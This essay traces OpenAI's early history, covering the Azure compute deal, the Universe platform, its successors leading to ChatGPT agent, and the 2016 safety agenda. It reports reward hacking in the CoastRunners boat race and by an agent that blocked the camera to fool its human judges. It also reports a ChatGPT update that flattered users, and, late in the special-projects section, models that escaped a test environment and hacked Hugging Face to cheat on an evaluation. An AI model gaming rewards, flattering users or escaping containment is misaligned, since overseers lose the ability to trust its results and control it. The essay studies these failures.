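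On 15 November, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) publicly announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that Microsoft's Azure would become OpenAI's primary cloud, but didn't mention a price. They called access to "more and faster computers" one of the most important factors for accelerating progress, especially in reinforcement learning and generative models. They expected to use "thousands to tens of thousands of these machines" in the coming months, both to run more experiments and to train bigger models.

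*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the September emails containing Microsoft's terms. On 16 September Altman sent Musk a non-binding term sheet offering $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years. OpenAI would have to pay the full $10 million even if it used less. It would also evaluate three Microsoft products, give feedback on them, and "evangelize" them and Azure to other researchers and developers. Musk replied that the offer "actually made me feel nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could end the arrangement. Altman said he had reacted the same way to the evangelizing clause and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. But his team wanted some certainty that the machines would be available.

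Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m", with no evangelizing and either side free to end the agreement at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in "active messaging". The $50 million was almost certainly the discount, though a 2024 GeekWire report treated it as a payment by OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes a 2017 email in which a Microsoft executive described the deal as $10 million for $60 million of Azure services. He added that Microsoft had projected a $15 million loss over three years, and that OpenAI would use up the whole amount in half that time.

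PC Gamer also reports that OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour, compared with a list price of $1.15. Spent entirely on GPUs, the $10 million would buy about 42 million hours, enough to run roughly 1,600 GPUs continuously for three years. Ten thousand GPUs would have used it up in under six months. The "tens of thousands" in the public post could therefore only have described short bursts, unless OpenAI expected to find more money.

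The public post kept some of what Musk disliked, though OpenAI no longer had to provide it. Brockman and his co-authors praised Azure's hardware, promised Microsoft feedback and welcomed it as another organization that believed in "democratizing access to AI". In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that the company had gained little marketing benefit and that OpenAI treated it "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". By then Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's much larger request for computing power to play Dota 2, and OpenAI took that project to Google. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

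The emphasis on computers in November was also a change for Sutskever, who had told Musk in February that big clusters mattered less than key ideas. By June 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He explained that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but not one big experiment faster, so a university could still compete with Google. The August 2016 post describes the same limitation: adding GPUs usually gave much less than a proportional speedup. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July 2017 he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but now expected researchers to find them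 if they had enough hardware.

### How Universe worked

OpenAI announced Universe on 5 December 2016 as a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat the world champion at Go, but it could not play another board game after being told the rules. Researchers usually trained each new agent from scratch, through tens of millions of trials that began with random actions. In *Universe* (2016), OpenAI proposed training a single agent on many different tasks so that it could use that experience to master an unfamiliar one quickly.

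Gym already had a standard interface, but someone had to write or adapt each environment for it. With Universe, the agent used a program the way a person does. OpenAI packaged the program in a container with all the software it needed to run on any suitable computer. A remote-desktop system called VNC sent the screen image to the agent and carried its key presses and mouse movements back. Where a task had a score, a second connection delivered the reward. Universe passed the pixels and the reward through Gym's usual `step` command. Because this didn't require access to the program's code, an agent could in principle edit photographs, fill in spreadsheets or browse the web.

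On the Atari, researchers could find the score, which served as the reward, in the game's memory, but every Flash game (a small game that ran in a web browser) stored it differently. Ordinary text-recognition software struggled with odd fonts and moving backgrounds, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen.

The pictures were another difficulty. OpenAI wanted one program to control 20 environments at 60 frames a second, which would mean handling this much data if it copied every frame in full:

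1024 × 768 pixels × 3 bytes × 60 frames × 20 environments ≈ 2.8 billion bytes a second

OpenAI rounded this up to 3 gigabytes. Its engineers wrote a VNC client that kept a copy of each screen and updated it piece by piece, which let them run dozens of environments at full speed with a delay of about a tenth of a second.

Most of the thousand environments OpenAI announced for Universe couldn't be used for reinforcement learning. The release had 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 had reward functions. An agent could see the other games and press keys in them, but it had no score to learn from. In the software's documentation, OpenAI counted "a few hundred" environments with rewards, including Atari games and browser tasks. The announcement also listed the game *Grand Theft Auto V* among the environments released that day, but according to the documentation it wasn't included yet. Electronic Arts,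 Valve and other companies had given permission for games such as *Portal*, which OpenAI still had to integrate.

Other laboratories were building environments too. Jack Clark, OpenAI's communications director, wrote about the launch in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He said AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation, whereas before it had been fixed datasets. He mentioned DeepMind's work with *StarCraft II*, Facebook's tools for the original *StarCraft* and Microsoft's *Minecraft*-based platform.

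### What the agents could do

Delay was the main technical worry, because a Universe environment kept running while the agent decided what to do. OpenAI tested this with Pong at four times normal speed. After an hour of training, its starter agent reached a score of +17, equivalent to winning 21 to 4. People playing the same version managed only −11, or 10 to 21, because the game was too fast for them. The result is good evidence that an agent could learn quick reactions through a remote desktop, but it provides little evidence about general intelligence.

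Over the public internet, the agent's reaction time averaged 150 milliseconds: 110 for the picture to arrive, 10 for the agent to choose an action, and 30 for the action to have an effect. Human reaction time averages about 250 milliseconds. With the agent and the game on the same machine, the agent's reaction time fell to 40 milliseconds. In slither.io, an online game about snakes, OpenAI usually had its agent act only five times a second. Acting more often would have put more steps between an action and its reward, and the algorithms of the day had trouble connecting the two across many steps.

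OpenAI also trained agents on several Flash racing games, including the boat race described in its December post on reward hacking. Browser tasks were harder, and reinforcement learning failed on some that agents could learn through behavioral cloning, which trains them to copy recorded human actions.

Agents rarely reached a reward by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a single mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions on a website, and learning stalls if the agent never completes one. In *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), agents choose among four kinds of mouse action at 1,024 positions on a small web page, or 4,096 possibilities at every step. If a task took three steps and only one choice was right each time, random choices would succeed about once in 69 billion attempts. Real buttons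 cover more than one position, which improves the odds, but a longer form quickly worsens them.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

OpenAI replaced Universe after sixteen months. In *Retro Contest* (2018), published on 5 April, it introduced a new platform, Gym Retro. It admitted that it hadn't been able to get good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. The repositories for Universe and OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* now carry the same notice directing users to Retro. The *universe-starter-agent* repository was last changed on 7 April 2018.

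These faults came from the design that made Universe so general. The game and the agent ran on separate clocks, so the same key press could land on a different frame each time, and a researcher couldn't repeat an experiment exactly. Games also ran only in real time, so an agent couldn't get weeks of practice in a day. If the network misread a score, the agent learned from a false reward. Retro used emulators, programs that imitate old game consoles, and read the score from known places in the console's memory. This was more reliable, but it meant giving up the idea that any program could be an environment.

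Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on an agent for operating web pages in the Universe project, gave a different explanation in 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the work was "way too early". In his view, an agent that started by clicking and typing at random earned rewards too rarely to learn, and researchers needed to train a language model first and build the agent on top of it. OpenAI's reasons explain why it moved its games research to another platform, but Karpathy's account better explains the failure on websites, where the agent would have had almost no rewards to learn from even with faster and more reliable software.

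In the launch post, OpenAI promised to release a benchmark for transfer learning "in upcoming weeks", along with a large public dataset of people using Universe environments. Neither seems to have appeared for Universe, and the documentation still lists the dataset as upcoming. With Retro, OpenAI released narrower versions of both, a transfer benchmark and human recordings for the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. Contestants could train an agent on one set of levels and then had about 18 hours of play on each test level. Training on the earlier levels nearly doubled one standard algorithm's score, but the score remained far below those of people who had played each test level for an hour. Retro eventually covered about 1,000 games, and OpenAI archived it in May 2026.

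### From Mini World of Bits to ChatGPT agent

The browser tasks lasted longer than the rest of Universe. Universe included 80 of them, called Mini World of Bits, ranging from clicking a particular button to answering a message in an imitation email program. OpenAI compared them to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, as a simple test that might show which methods would work on full websites. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) added tasks on real sites. They paid people online to write questions and record themselves finding the answers, and saved the web traffic so that agents could practice on a copy that didn't change. Agents completed a range of the tasks, but "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (*World of Bits*, quoted in The Decoder). Liu and colleagues later extended the small tasks into a benchmark called MiniWoB++.

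DeepMind closed the gap on these small tasks five years later. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) combined behavioral cloning with reinforcement learning, as the 2017 paper had. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours of human demonstrations, and cloning alone had solved only 5% more tasks than random actions. DeepMind collected about 6,300 hours from 77 people, covering 104 tasks. Its agent matched the average human score, but did much worse when trained with either method alone. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked a large enough dataset.

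This complicates Karpathy's explanation, since DeepMind's agent learned from scratch, with a basic vocabulary of 370 words and no pretrained language model. Enough demonstrations could evidently make up for the lack of one on a fixed set of small tasks. It would be much harder to record people using every website and program an agent might need to use. A language model helps there because its training text already includes a lot about flights, forms and shopping.

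According to OpenAI's staff, its later computer-using agents descend from this work. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, and later that year it combined Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu of the development team said that the computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". He guessed that the team had used about 100,000 times as much computing as the original project. The example settings for OpenAI's computer-use tool that Willison reproduced specify a display of 1024 by 768 pixels, the same size as in the earlier work.

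The training changed a lot. Chu said that a model must be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning begins, and his team had spent two or three years getting it to understand web pages well enough. The agent then practiced on difficult tasks and received a reward for completing them correctly and efficiently. His colleague Edward Sun said that the method works as long as someone can grade the result, so people still have to design rewards, as they did when OpenAI trained a network to read scores in Flash games. The interface also became less strict. ChatGPT agent could use a mouse, read pages as text, run code or connect directly to other services, and it learned for itself when to use each. In 2025 it still had trouble choosing a date from a calendar menu.

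In the Universe post, OpenAI suggested that future agents might manage people's email and calendars. Its later ChatGPT agent could shop online, research restaurants and build spreadsheets, and it once worked on a task for an hour. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, told Sequoia Capital that users still had to start every task, and that future agents should do things for people without being asked.

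## The safety posts and the special projects

OpenAI's first blog post about research on preventing harm from AI came on 21 June 2016, the day after the technical goals.

### The five problems

OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Brockman, announced a paper "led by Google Brain researchers" with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. The two main authors, Amodei and Chris Olah, were both at Google Brain. Of the six authors, only John Schulman was listed under OpenAI. Christiano was listed under Berkeley, though OpenAI had already announced his arrival. In December, after Amodei had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI called the paper "our research paper" on its blog.

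*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong.

A designer may give the system the wrong objective, for instance by leaving something out. Christiano and Brockman's example was a robot that has to move an object without breaking anything, although nobody has programmed a penalty for each possible breakage. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box, it has no reason to go around a vase in its path. The paper's name for this problem is "negative side effects". One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment, so that at step *t* the robot earns

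*r*ₜ − λ*d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

Here *d* measures how far the present state *s*ₜ differs from the starting state *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The robot would then lose reward even for changes it didn't cause, so it would try to stop people from moving things. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

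A system can also satisfy its objective in an easy way that defeats the purpose, which is called reward hacking. Christiano and Brockman imagined a robot meant to minimize the number of dirty surfaces in a building. If its reward depends on the dirt it sees, it can avoid looking, and if it is rewarded for each surface it cleans, it can make new dirt and clean that up. Amodei and colleagues connected this to Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may normally indicate how much it has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. They also cited an older experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that kept time and instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

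In other cases the designer knows what a good result looks like, but checking often is impractical. The paper's term for the search for a solution is "scalable oversight". Christiano and Brockman's example was an agent that tries to clean a room the way its user would like best. Because the user rarely gives feedback, training has to rely on signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt. In a podcast whose text Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei said that a robot could ask its owner about every object it found, but nobody would buy a robot that interrupted them every two minutes. It would have to learn some subtle distinctions by itself, for example that a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

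The paper suggested studying this with agents that see their reward in only a small fraction of episodes and must learn which more readily available signals predict it. An Atari agent, for example, might receive its true reward a few times and learn that the on-screen score is a good substitute. Researchers could make the test harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one.

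Even with the right objective, a system can cause harm because of how it learns. An agent has to explore, and safe exploration means doing so without making permanent mistakes, such as falling off a ledge while learning to find its way around. The fifth problem, distributional shift, arises when a system is given data unlike its training data. Christiano and Brockman wanted an image classifier to show uncertainty about a new kind of picture instead of confidently mislabeling it. Amodei had seen the same fault in speech recognition, where systems trained on clear recordings of unaccented Americans did terribly with accents or background noise.

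### Safety as accident prevention

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents partly to avoid arguments about superintelligence, which they thought often became speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The approach won over some skeptics. Amodei told Conn's listeners that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term risk, had said that the right people were asking the right questions.

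Accidental unsafe behavior may look like ordinary bad engineering. In their discussion of reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that each bad objective may be one designer's mistake, fixable by writing a better one. That would leave little for machine-learning research to do. They replied that the same causes recur in very different systems. For example, designers often can't measure the result they want and have to reward what a sensor can detect, so a method for dealing with that would be useful for many tasks.

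The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its own agenda that summer. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) covered several of the same topics as the Google-led paper, which they thought valuable, but they wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems. They considered a fix unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

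Some of the ideas in "Concrete Problems" would fail this test. One was to prevent an agent from learning how its reward is calculated. Another was to leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that used it. Amodei and colleagues admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing something less obvious.

Amodei defended the practical approach by arguing that researchers learn most when they can test a problem, see which parts of it are real, and try again. He thought the dangers Bostrom described were largely the same problems in a much more powerful system, so work on weak systems should eventually help with strong ones. Taylor and colleagues argued that fixes might not carry over, because a smarter system is better at finding loopholes. An objective that seems safe with a weak learner may fail with a strong one.

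### The special projects

"Concrete Problems" left aside deliberate misuse and computer security as important but separate problems. OpenAI took up both five weeks later, on 28 July, when Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) listed four problems in *Special projects* and invited machine-learning experts to apply to start work on them at OpenAI.

One project was to detect whether someone was secretly using a breakthrough AI system. Sutskever and his co-authors reasoned that as more organizations put more money into AI, it became more likely that one of them would make an undisclosed advance and use it maliciously. They suggested looking for signs in the news, financial markets and online games. OpenAI seems never to have announced such a detector. Since 2024 it has published reports on people who misuse its own models. It can see those people's accounts, but it would have no such access to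 another organization's secret system.

OpenAI also wanted an agent that could win online programming competitions, because a program that could write other programs would be "for obvious reasons, very powerful". Of the special projects, this one turned out best. In September 2025 OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved eleven.

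The third proposal was for AI that could defend computers against hackers who used AI themselves. Sutskever and colleagues predicted that breaking into computer systems would be an early use of the technology. OpenAI later worked on defense, and in October 2025 it introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches software for security flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The 2016 post had discussed attacks by people using AI, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered this one.

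The last project was a very large simulation in which many agents would interact, learn over a long period, discover language and pursue a variety of goals. The post gave no separate reason for it. OpenAI later built parts of it. In 2017 Mordatch and Abbeel got a small group of simulated agents to develop a simple language, and in 2019 OpenAI released Neural MMO, a game world where large numbers of agents competed for food and water. OpenAI does not seem to have combined language, long-term learning and varied goals in one large simulation.

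### The boat race

The blog's best-known example of reward hacking came from Universe. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which Clark and Amodei published on 21 December 2016, described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

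The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle and timed each pass to hit them just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, and its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. Clark and Amodei didn't publish the actual scores or the number of human players.

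An invented example shows why training would favor circling. Suppose finishing the race earns 1,000 points and ends it, each trip around a loop of targets earns 120, and the agent has time either to finish or to make ten trips. Ten trips earn 1,200 points, so an agent trained to increase its score should never finish. A bigger prize for finishing helps only if the race is short. Even with a prize of 2,000, an agent with time for seventeen trips would earn more by circling, with 2,040 points. Amodei and colleagues had suggested capping rewards, but a cap of 1,000 on the total would only make the two strategies equally good.

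The learning algorithm had worked, since it found a very good way to raise the number it was given. A weaker algorithm might have missed the lagoon and ended up racing more normally. Taylor and colleagues had described almost this situation a few months earlier, writing that a learner rewarded with a game's score would exploit any glitch that gave many points and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. The experiment also supports the reply in "Concrete Problems" to the charge of careless design, since Amodei's own laboratory made this mistake six months after he had helped write the paper about it.

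The targets and their points came from the game, though people often retell the story as if OpenAI had added the points. OpenAI's error was to treat the game's score as a measure of racing. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, used the story to illustrate badly designed "shaping", which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a distant goal. Designers who add a bad shaping reward can remove it, but without the targets OpenAI's agent would have had almost nothing to learn from.

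A well-designed shaping reward might actually have prevented the problem. Let Φ(*s*) be the boat's distance along the course in state *s*, and let each move earn

Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

A boat that circles back to its starting point loses exactly the reward it gained, so it earns nothing from the loop (ignoring any discount on later rewards). Krakovna and colleagues noted that shaping rewards can change the best strategy unless they have this form, called "potential-based". But to use such a reward in CoastRunners, OpenAI would have had to work out the boat's position from the screen image. Retro made this easier. In the 2018 *Sonic* contest, OpenAI rewarded agents for moving right and took the reward back when they moved left.

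### The proposed remedies

Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to depend less on handwritten reward functions. An agent could learn from demonstrations, copying people instead of maximizing a score. That would probably have worked in CoastRunners, since nearly everyone tries to finish the race. But it requires people who can do the task well, and the agent has little guidance in situations the demonstrations don't cover, which is the distributional-shift problem again. OpenAI later used demonstrations as a first stage in training its assistants. People wrote good answers, and the language model learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began.

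Another suggestion was to use transfer learning to infer a "common sense" reward function from many similar games. An agent that had seen many racing games might infer that the point of this one was to finish. Clark and Amodei had the most doubts about this idea. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in the training games, the agent might wrongly treat it as unimportant in a new setting where the stakes were higher. They also worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a neural network give badly wrong answers. If a network calculates the reward, it may assign high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and training will lead the agent to seek them out. OpenAI seems not to have pursued this version of transfer learning. Even in its *Sonic* contest, the organizers wrote the reward function themselves.

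The third remedy was human feedback, in which people judge the agent's performance or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought "a very small amount" of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. People can't judge every action, so a network has to learn to predict their judgments, and Clark and Amodei's worry about adversarial examples applies to that network too.

OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017, in a paper led by Christiano with Amodei among the authors. The method showed a person two short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. A network called a reward model assigned a reward to each step, and training adjusted it to match the person's choices, using this formula for the probability that the person prefers clip A:

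*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*_A) / (exp(*R*_A) + exp(*R*_B))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the total rewards the model gives to the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts about an 88% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's total and raises B's. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's predictions as its reward. Its new behavior supplies more clips to compare.

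A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. It is hard to write a reward function for a backflip. The method also worked well on Enduro, an Atari racing game. People tended to favor clips in which the car was getting closer to passing others, so the agent was rewarded for progress that the game's score didn't count. This is good evidence for what Clark and Amodei had guessed about the boat, although they never reported trying the method on CoastRunners.

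The 2017 experiments also produced a new kind of reward hacking. An agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judges into rewarding it. The researchers could help the judges by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. It is much harder to help someone judge a long legal argument or a large computer program, because they may not know enough to notice a mistake. "Concrete Problems" had called this problem scalable oversight, and human feedback doesn't solve it.

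A reward model can also be wrong when the judges are right, because its scores for behavior they never saw are only estimates. In 2022 Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model, using a larger model in place of human judges. The larger model's scores for the answers rose at first and then fell with further training, while the imperfect model's scores kept rising. A related problem led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI blamed partly on a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More feedback can correct such errors once someone notices them, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, but the agent keeps searching for new ones. In its 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI still called reward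 hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations".
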